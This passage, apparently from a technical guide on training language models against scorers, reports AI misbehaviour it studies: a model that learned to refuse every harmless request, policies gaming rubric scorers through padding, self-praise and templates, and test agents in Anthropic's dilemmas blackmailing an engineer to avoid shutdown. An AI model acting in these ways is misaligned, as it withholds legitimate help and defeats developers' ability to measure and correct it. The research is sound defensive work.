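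### Balancing compliance against usefulness

The model trained on human safety data was a second attempt. The first model refused every harmless request in the evaluation, so it also received a perfect safety score.

Mu and colleagues traced the failure to the comparisons used to train the reward model. Annotators had ranked four responses to each prompt, but only a third of the comparisons for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad example. The data therefore had three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model learned to give refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers, and the policy learned to refuse. Safety comparisons made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause the failure. For the second attempt, the researchers included a refusal in every comparison for a harmless request.

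Training on any single objective that a refusal can satisfy risks teaching the model to refuse too often. A response that declines to discuss money never breaks the financial-advice rule. If the compliance score were the only reward, "I can't help with that" would receive nearly the maximum for every prompt, including a question about what an index fund is. Accurate human labels would not prevent this, because the refusal does comply with the rule.

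The reward therefore needs a term for usefulness, as in Sparrow's combined reward. The training prompts also have to include plenty of questions that the policy should answer. Mu and colleagues found that changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal. When they dropped the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts, over-refusals rose only slightly, probably because their rules already penalised refusing a harmless request. A scorer for the financial-advice rule has no such penalty, so leaving out the usefulness term would increase over-refusals more.

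### Filtering and reinforcement learning need different scorers

*The Verification Horizon* argues that developers should choose a scorer to suit the training method. A filter needs few false positives, since the model will be trained to imitate every bad response that passes. It can reject many good responses if there are plenty of candidates. Reinforcement learning uses all the scores, so the scorer has to rank responses correctly and spread their scores out. If an evaluator gives nearly every response a low score, the policy will learn almost nothing from it, even if all the responses are flawed.

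The Qwen team compared four models as evaluators of complete software projects. Each evaluator scored projects up to 10, and the team checked the scores against the share of unit tests that each project passed. Kendall's tau measures how well the evaluator ranked projects for the same task. The last two columns describe the projects that would survive a filter set at 8:

| Evaluator | Picked the best project | Kendall's tau | Average unit-test score of kept projects | Projects kept |
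|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.579 | 0.615 | 139 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.553 | 0.595 | 129 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.493 | 0.610 | 133 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.420 | 0.611 | 118 |

Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked projects much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the projects it passed were slightly worse on average. Each set had fewer than 140 projects, so the differences in the fourth column could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that Qwen's much better ranking did not visibly improve its filtering.

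The team then fine-tuned a coding model on filtered projects. With 9,139 examples, the model scored 23.5 after training on projects that had passed the filter and 21.6 after training on a random sample, up from 11.4 before fine-tuning. But training for longer on all 19,050 unfiltered projects gave 24.8. Filtering helped when the amount of training data was fixed, but it helped less than using about twice as much data. The team didn't test its claim about reinforcement learning on these projects.

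*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for picking the best of several responses, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. For instance, a scorer might rank three responses perfectly with scores of 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. Picking the highest-scoring response works, but differences that small barely change the policy in training. GRPO would enlarge the differences, along with any noise of the same size.

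Scores bunched at the top of a scale cause the same problem. *CogEvol* (2026), a paper on a system that generates learning environments, measured how often the system's judge gave pages 4 or 5 out of 5. It rewrote the judge's prompts to spread the scores over more of the scale, then checked the new scores against human ratings of 128 pages.

A wide spread is useful only if it reflects real differences between responses. *Thomson* (2026) describes a low-compute check to run before training, which compares the spread of scores between responses to the same prompt with the noise in the judge's scores. For the financial-advice scorer, developers could score each of eight responses five times. If the averages for different responses vary by about 0.20 and repeated scores for one response vary by about 0.05, most of the spread reflects real differences. If the two figures are similar, much of what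 the policy learns will be noise. The check doesn't show whether the stable differences relate to the objective, so developers still need human labels.

*RAR^2* (2026) applies a similar idea during training. It collects several verdicts on each rubric item, estimates how reliable the item is, and drops the unreliable ones from the reward. Policies trained this way beat strong baselines on three benchmarks, at two model sizes.

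### Whether agreement predicts training results

A scorer's agreement with reference labels is a good guide to how well it will pick the best of several responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' accuracy on its benchmark and the quality of the responses they picked on other tasks. However, this correlation was measured without training a policy on the scores.

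Training a policy on the most accurate judge's scores often does not produce the best policy. Raychev and colleagues first trained a large reference model on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its verdicts, some answering immediately and others reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often.

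The result usually reversed when the judges were used to train policies. Judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, based on the reference model's scores. Their policies led by an average of 126 Elo points when each policy was measured at its best, which on the usual scale means winning about two thirds of head-to-head comparisons. In another experiment, a reasoning judge saved partway through training, with 79.2 percent accuracy, produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3 percent accuracy.

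No person compared the final stories. The reference model may have favoured stories from policies trained with the immediate judges, since it also answered immediately and came from the same model family as those judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, the stories from those policies won only 42. High ratings didn't guarantee good writing either, since 94 percent of the stories from one highly rated policy had the same opening line.

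Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a milder mismatch between judge accuracy and training results in medicine and science. They compared judges that marked each rubric criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Training on ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, but chance alone would produce at least 10 about 23 percent of the time. With the stronger of two judges, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though that judge was less accurate with ratings in all four accuracy tests. This is probably because ratings produced fewer ties, which gave GRPO more groups to learn from. Stronger models supplied both the accuracy labels and the final grades, so this study doesn't measure agreement with people either.

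Ties can also limit the benefit of a better scorer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used questions with known answers, and its scorer's probabilities were about twice as close to the truth as those of the comparison judge. But in 57 percent of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. The policy could learn little from better scores for those groups, so the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to it.

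Large differences in accuracy do matter. Raychev and colleagues found that training a 4-billion-parameter immediate judge, instead of using it off the shelf, raised its policy's best rating from 476 to 961. When Mu and colleagues tried larger and more accurate graders, the policy's safety stayed about the same but it refused fewer harmless requests. Poor agreement with the labels is therefore a good reason to reject a scorer. Among scorers that agree well with them, a lead of a few points is weak evidence about which one will train the better policy. A much better test is to train a policy briefly with each scorer and have people compare the resulting policies.

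### How the choice of judge changes the policy

*Judging the Judges*, a paper on rubric rewards that shares its main title with the study of length bias above, trained the same small model on medical questions with five different judges. The rubrics and the training method stayed the same. The researchers tested the policies on the English part of HealthBench:

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score |
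|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |

Changing the judge used in training changed the test score by up to 0.043, about half the improvement from training with the best judge over no training. GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the test grader, which could have favoured the policy trained with it, but a grader from another model family gave a similar ranking.

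The judges also affected the length of responses. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97 percent of responses reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 4 percent before training. Under that limit, the policy scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, because most of its answers were cut short. For a policy trained with GPT-4o mini, a length penalty reduced the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314.

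*QUBRIC* (2026) found that a judge with 32 billion parameters trained policies about as well as both a 235-billion-parameter judge and a leading commercial model, so a larger judge isn't necessarily better. The commercial judge rewarded longer responses, so more answers from the policy it trained hit the length limit.

*Judging the Judges* also tested whether two judges are better than one. Averaging the scores of Gemini and DeepSeek gave a policy score of 0.307, between the results for each judge alone. The researchers then excluded responses on which the judges' ratings differed by more than 30 percent of the scale, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They replaced each such response's reward with the average of the rest of its group, which makes its advantage 0. This affected about 5 percent of responses and raised the policy's score to 0.347.

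The best result, 0.364, came from DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, with the same exclusion rule and an average weighted toward the more certain rating. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, the corresponding ensemble scored 0.412, not significantly different from the best single judge's 0.406.

The HealthBench gain is also less certain than it looks. The researchers chose the 30 percent cut-off using 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts, where it gave a score of 0.330. With a cut-off of 35 percent, which excluded 2 percent of responses instead of 5, the score was 0.273, lower than with no exclusions (0.314). Such a small change in the data seems unlikely to matter so much, so chance differences between training runs may be large. That would also make the ranking of the five judges less certain.

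For a compliance rule, excluding responses on which the judges disagree can remove real violations from the training data. If one judge correctly flags a polite general statement as financial advice and the other does not, the policy learns nothing from that response. Developers could have people label a sample of the excluded responses to see whether they are mostly noise or mostly violations that only one judge flagged.

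### CALLM, trained on a legal-compliance judge

In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) used a judge's scores to train CALLM, a legal compliance model. CALLM checks whether sentences from companies' modern slavery statements meet reporting criteria under Australian law, such as describing how the company would remedy a case of slavery. It must also explain each decision by reference to the rules.

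The researchers trained CALLM, a 3-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with four equally weighted rewards. Two were for correct formatting, and one was for matching the human label. For the fourth, a 7-billion-parameter judge model read the rules and scored CALLM's explanation and answer from 0 to 1.

CALLM's average F1 against human labels across nine criteria was 0.639, compared with 0.559 for the same model trained without the judge's score and 0.617 for GPT-4o with three examples in its prompt. The gain over the version trained without the judge is the best evidence that the judge helped, because the test labels came from people. The judge also gave CALLM's explanations higher scores than GPT-4o's, 0.74 to 0.53, but CALLM had trained on that judge's scores. In a blind comparison of 54 pairs of responses from CALLM and GPT-4o, five volunteers gave CALLM 74.1 percent of their votes. They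 didn't compare CALLM with the version trained without the judge, so their preference may be due as much to the rest of the training as to the judge's scores.

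## Checking that training improved the behaviour and not only the score

Suppose that training on the financial-advice scorer raises the policy's compliance rate, as measured by that scorer, from 80 to 98 percent. The policy may have stopped giving advice, or it may have learned to word its advice in ways that the scorer passes. The tests that developers ran before training can't show which happened, because the policy now writes different responses. Developers need people or models whose verdicts weren't used in training to judge the new responses.

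### Why a tested scorer can fail in training

Training favours responses that the scorer overrates as well as responses that are really better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, begin with the simplest case, in which a score is the true quality plus independent random noise. If both follow a normal distribution and the noise averages zero, then among responses with a given score

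expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_n),

where V_q is the variance of the quality and V_n the variance of the noise. If V_q is 4 and V_n is 1, a response that scores 5 points above average is only 4 points better on average. Noise of this kind makes training look more successful than it is, but quality still rises with the score.

Quality can fall once the policy produces responses unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the scorer's training data, the scorer may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after that has stopped helping.

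To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people, since human labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons and optimised a policy against each. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the stand-in's score closely fitted

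true score = d × (α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, so a smaller β allows more training before the decline. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

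A KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It slowed the policy's movement but didn't raise the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their experiment also leaves out any difference between human labels and what developers actually want, because it defined the true score as the stand-in's score.

### The Scale AI study

Researchers often call a rise in the score without a matching improvement in behaviour "reward hacking". Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI studied it with current prompted scorers in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A scorer marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met.

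The researchers ran the training once in each field with GPT-4o mini as the scorer and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses, but only for evaluation. Before training, the two scorers compared as follows:

| | GPT-4o mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
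| Agreement with the panel's majority, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Macro F1 against human experts, medicine | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Macro F1 against human experts, science | 74.5 | 80.1 |

The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against the expert labels, about the same as gpt-oss-120b. The experts made about 3,200 criterion judgements in each field, on responses by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Their labels therefore show that the panel can apply rubrics about as well as the stronger scorer, but not that it judges a trained policy's responses correctly. The two training scorers were only 4 to 6 points apart on the human labels, and a developer might accept that difference to save money.

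### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts. They looked at the criteria that the training scorer credited at this check but not at the previous one, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the scorer newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 90 of them, the rate is 45 percent. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as rejected, which keeps the figure conservative as long as the panel rarely rejects criteria wrongly.

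With GPT-4o mini as the scorer, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With gpt-oss-120b, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with GPT-4o mini on the medical questions, showed about the same rise as the smaller policy.

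This rate is hard to interpret because newly credited criteria include the scorer's random mistakes. Suppose a policy doesn't change and its responses meet 300 of 1,000 criteria. If the scorer randomly credits 5 percent of the unmet criteria and misses 3 percent of the met ones at each check, about 42 criteria will be newly credited at the second check. About 33 of them will be wrong, giving a rate of 79 percent without any training. The rate can also rise when real improvement slows, because random mistakes then make up more of the new credits.

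A second measurement makes it more likely that the policy really got worse. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain while the training scorer's rewards were still rising. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance differences between runs may account for some of these results.

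### Three kinds of scorer error

The researchers had a model explain each of 53,447 cases in which the scorer wrongly gave credit, and sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36 percent, the response met only part of a requirement, such as giving a drug's dose when the criterion also required its main side effect. In 35 percent, the scorer credited something the response never stated, such as a reason that a reader could guess. In the other 29 percent, it accepted a related statement in place of the exact one, or checked only that the response was on the right topic.

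GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. A developer could therefore look for these errors before training starts. In the largest subgroup, the scorer accepts a response that has only one of two required elements. Splitting a criterion that contains "and" into two would address this.

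### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no outside scorer. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten responses to each question, and then measured how probable those responses were with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it.

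If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of responses without seeing the rubric. This check works only if the responses written with the rubric are good, and they were. Even before training, the panel gave the model's medical responses 0.75 when the model was shown the rubric, while no checkpoint of the GPT-4o mini run scored above 0.38 without it.

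In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training scorer's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop training earlier. Measuring the gap takes few resources, which makes it a practical way to decide when to use the panel. It can't detect a fault in the rubric, because it measures only how close the policy's responses are to those it would write if it were shown the rubric.

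### When the rubric is at fault

A scorer can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse responses. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained by gpt-oss-120b. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 percent. Their average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, were:

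| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward a response for containing something made up 90 percent of the rubrics' weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content less than 9 percent. The policy's responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones.

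The size of the decline depends partly on the judges' instructions. The prompt for the rubric-free comparison told them to count false claims and to rate long lists with errors below short, accurate answers. This standard is reasonable, but it penalizes the style that the rubrics encouraged. No people compared the responses. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The result is good evidence that quality can fall without the rubric score reflecting it, but weaker evidence of how large the loss would seem to users.

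A rule against financial advice only forbids something, so a refusal always satisfies it. The evaluation after training therefore has to include raters or models that judge how useful the responses are without seeing the rule.

### Deliberately creating the failure

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which fault in the scorer the policy has learned to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately added faults to the scorer. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the response. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a fixed structure. The team trained Qwen3 4B with each feature on two datasets, one of medical questions and one of detailed instructions.

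In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the total reward rose while the ordinary score stalled or fell. Self-praise did the most damage on the medical data. The policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the fault.

Wang and colleagues defined the start of the hacking as the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed set thresholds. Across six runs, the hacking started anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On each dataset, it started earlier when the feature was already more common in good responses than in poor ones, because a policy that is learning to give better responses then picks up the feature along with them. Six runs is a small sample, but because hacking can start this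 late, a trial run of 200 steps without hacking would be weak evidence that a longer run is safe.

The researchers also built an agent that uses training records to find when the shortcut began. It reads the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrows down the starting step. The better version found all six cases, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of one run in which the shortcut spread gradually. A simpler monitor that judged samples from fixed steps one at a time missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often either method raises false alarms. An alert from such an agent is a reason to have people read the responses.

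### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the score harder to exploit. They first confirmed that a model can learn to exploit it. They trained Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o mini as the scorer and tested it every 20 steps on a separate benchmark, with both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. On medical questions, the Claude score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the GPT-4o mini score rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the Claude score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

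One remedy is to ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step. A template that satisfies the "well organised" criterion then gains nothing from it on the steps that leave it out. All responses to the same prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, since otherwise a response could score higher merely because its criteria were easier.

Yang and colleagues use variance to explain the intended effect. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion is left out independently with 50 percent probability, both leads average 2 points. The first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1, so responses that depend on a single criterion get a less reliable reward. The researchers regard this as motivation for the method and have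 not shown that it is why the method works.

The table gives the Claude score at its best and averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The late scores improved on both benchmarks, but the science policies' scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave a worse late medical score than dropping none. Dropping groups of similar criteria together helped further. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each independently with 50 percent probability removes all three an eighth of the time, while dropping them as a group with the same probability removes all three half the time.

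The medical gains are uncertain. Yang and colleagues repeated the 50 percent dropout setting only once, with a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical questions. Late in training, one run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 3-point difference between identical runs is larger than the 2-point medical gain in the table, though well below the 7-point gain in science.

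Stopping at the peak would have achieved most of what dropout did, since the best scores hardly changed on medicine and rose by only about 2 points on science. Dropout is mainly useful to a developer who might train for too long. It also needs a rubric with several criteria, because a single financial-advice rule leaves nothing to drop. If developers split that rule into questions and left one out, some violations would not be penalised at that step.

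### Improving on the test without improving elsewhere

Even if a scorer is right about every response, its scores can mislead when the test resembles the training too closely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. The company's tests placed an AI agent in a fictional dilemma where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases, averaged over three tests.

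The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and used a model judge to keep only responses in which the assistant behaved well. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these reduced misbehaviour on the tests to 15 percent. When they prompted the model to reason more about its values as it wrote the training responses, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent.

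However, training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those tests.

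Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the assistant had no chance to misbehave in the way the tests measured. Training on about 3 million tokens of this data matched the test result from training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did better in the audit. The evidence comes from one company's models and audits, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the audits cover a limited set of failures.

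A second scorer would not have revealed this problem if it had judged only more dilemmas of the same kind. Developers therefore have to keep some kinds of situations, as well as some scorers, out of training and save them for the final test. If the training prompts for the financial-advice rule are about loans and index funds, the final test could include a question about pensions, a long conversation in which the user gradually reveals a debt, and a request to edit a letter to a bank.

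### Whether a panel of models is independent enough

A reference panel is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the training scorer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

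By the same formula, a panel of three judges with that correlation provides about as much information as 1.7 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

If a policy finds wording that both the training scorer and the panel wrongly reward, both scores rise and the exploitation rate stays low. This also complicates the comparison between the two scorers in the Scale AI study. Mahmoud and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b for its high agreement with the panel, so its low exploitation rate may partly reflect mistakes it shares with the panel. They acknowledge that they can't rule out such shared mistakes.

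Yang and colleagues partly defend the reference judge. A judge that always scores 10 points too low still gives higher scores when quality rises, so a fixed bias can't make the reference score fall while the training score climbs.

This defence fails if the effect of the panel's bias changes as the policy changes. Suppose the panel gives long answers lower scores and training makes answers longer. The score could then fall even though the answers comply just as well as before. Yang and colleagues recognise this possibility, so they also examined the responses. In science, every late response from the policy trained without dropout reached the length limit, and late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. This supports their interpretation, but it is not a human judgement of quality.

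A widening gap is also weaker evidence than a falling reference score. Suppose the training scorer makes no errors, and the panel's only error is to flag 20 percent of compliant responses. If true compliance rises from 50 to 90 percent, the training scorer's measured compliance rate rises by the same amount, while the panel's rises from 40 to 72 percent. The gap grows from 10 to 18 points even though the policy has improved and neither scorer has changed.

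Most importantly, the defence addresses only false alarms. When both curves rise, it gives no reason to think the policy has improved, because a shared error could raise both. Only human labels on the new responses can test whether the policy has improved, and those labels are reliable only if the raters aren't swayed by its new style.

### Labelling during training and deciding when to stop

Before training, developers should set aside a reference panel of models from different families than the training scorer, a group of human raters, and prompts that appear nowhere in training. They also need to write down how often they will check the model against these and what result will end the run, because a small decline in the results is easy to explain away while the training score is still rising.

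For the financial-advice rule, the policy might answer the same 500 held-back prompts every 100 steps. The training scorer and the panel score all the responses, and people label a random 200. The raters shouldn't know the scores or which step a response comes from. Each batch should include some responses from the starting policy, so that a change in the raters' standards doesn't look like a change in the policy. Suppose the compliance rates are:

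| Training step | Training scorer | Reference panel | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 79% | 78% |
| 100 | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| 200 | 93% | 89% | 88% |
| 300 | 96% | 88% | 86% |
| 400 | 98% | 84% | 81% |

A simple rule would be to stop training when the panel's rate has been below its best for two checks in a row, and keep the saved policy from the best check. Here the run ends at step 400 and the developers keep the policy from step 200. Waiting for a second check prevents one noisy result from ending the run. The rule should also end the run if needless refusals exceed a set limit.

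The human labels at each check give only a rough estimate. If the samples are independent, the 7-point fall between steps 200 and 400 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 14 points. It makes sense to collect most of the labels after the run has stopped. With 600 new labels each for the starting policy and the chosen one, an improvement from 78 to 88 percent would have an interval of about 6 to 14 points. These labels should come from new prompts, because the best result among several checks tends to be partly due to luck.

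People should also read the responses whose training scores rose most. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar measure for models that work with images. It takes only the test cases where the training reward is higher for the new response than for the one from before reinforcement learning, and a judge not used in training checks them for hacking. For a single rule, this measure is easier to calculate than the exploitation rate, which needs many criteria.

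Developers can also set a limit on how far the policy may move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of labelled comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among possible responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. If p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 5.3, and ten times as many support only about 7.6.

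The formula fitted the researchers' experiments well, but they used a large reward model in place of people and selected or reweighted responses without running reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Developers also don't know p in practice. The result gives good reason to expect slowly diminishing returns from more labels, but developers still need the measured curves to decide when to stop.

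After stopping, developers can retrain the scorer and resume training. At step 400 in the example, the scorer passes 98 percent of responses and people pass 81 percent, so at least 17 in every 100 responses are violations that the scorer passes. Developers can label more of these, add them to the scorer's training set and resume from step 200. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into k such rounds would add β × d × ln k to the final true score. They assume, without having tested it, that each new scorer is as robust as the last. Each round therefore needs its own human-labelled test set, drawn from the policy that is about to be trained.

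## Reporting a compliance rate from an imperfect scorer

After training, developers usually want to publish the share of responses that follow the rule, but the easiest figure to obtain is the share the scorer passes. The two differ because the scorer misses some violations and flags some compliant responses.

### Why the flagged share is not the violation rate

On its test set, the financial-advice scorer had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose it scores 10,000 responses, of which 400 are violations. It flags 320 of the violations and 480 of the 9,600 compliant responses. That is 800 responses, or 8 percent, although only 4 percent break the rule. Even if no response broke the rule, it would flag 5 percent.

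When violations are common, the scorer undercounts them. If half the responses broke the rule, it would flag only 42.5 percent of all responses. At a violation rate of 20 percent, its misses and false alarms cancel out, so the flagged share is correct.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls as violations become rarer and can be very low. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes prompted scorers that monitor MagicSchool's AI products for schools. At first, only 0.6 percent of their flags were correct. The company softened the rubrics, chose a model for each scorer separately, and flagged a response only if it failed every repeated run. This raised precision to 49 percent. The scorers still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures, but that doesn't show how many milder failures they miss under the softer rubrics.

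If developers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can work back from the flagged rate to the true one. The scorer flags some violations correctly and some compliant responses wrongly, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

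### Correcting the rates before and after fine-tuning

If the scorer flags 20 percent of the policy's responses before fine-tuning and 8 percent after it, the corrected rates are 0.15/0.75, or 20 percent, and 0.03/0.75, or 4 percent. Violations therefore fall by 80 percent, more than the 60 percent drop in the flagged rate.

This calculation assumes that the scorer catches the same share of violations as before. Fine-tuning makes that doubtful, because it rewards the violations that the scorer misses. If the policy has learned to write more of these and sensitivity has fallen to 0.40, the same flagged rate of 8 percent means a true rate of 0.03/0.35, or 8.6 percent. The estimate corrected with the old sensitivity would then be much further from the true rate than the uncorrected 8 percent.

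Specificity can change too. If the policy's compliant responses have become easier to recognise and specificity has risen to 0.98, while sensitivity has stayed at 0.80, the true rate is 7.7 percent.

The flagged rate is 8 percent in all these cases, so developers have to re-test the scorer on the new policy's responses. Even a small number of violations can be enough to detect a large drop in sensitivity. If the scorer catches 12 of 30 violations, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity is 0.25 to 0.58, well below 0.80.

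### How uncertain the corrected rate is

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate that covers two sources of uncertainty. The flagged rate comes from a limited number of scored responses, and the sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of human labels. If n is the number of scored responses, and people have labelled m_v violations and m_c compliant responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

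[f(1 − f)/n + v² × Se(1 − Se)/m_v + (1 − v)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_c] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where f is the flagged rate, v the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the estimate. The paper also makes small adjustments that improve the interval when there are few labels.

Suppose the scorer flags 8 percent of 10,000 responses as violations. Its sensitivity was estimated from 100 human-labeled violations, and its specificity from 900 human-labeled compliant responses. The corrected violation rate is 4 percent, with an interval of about 2 to 6 percent. A developer who ignored the scorer's errors would wrongly report 8 percent, give or take half a point. More than 80 percent of the variance in the corrected rate comes from uncertainty about specificity. Scoring a million responses instead of 10,000 would narrow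 the margin only from 2.0 to 1.9 points, and narrowing it further would require more human labels.

In the paper's simulations, which used 1,000 scored responses and 200 labels, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time, as it should. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except near the few rates where the scorer's errors cancel out.

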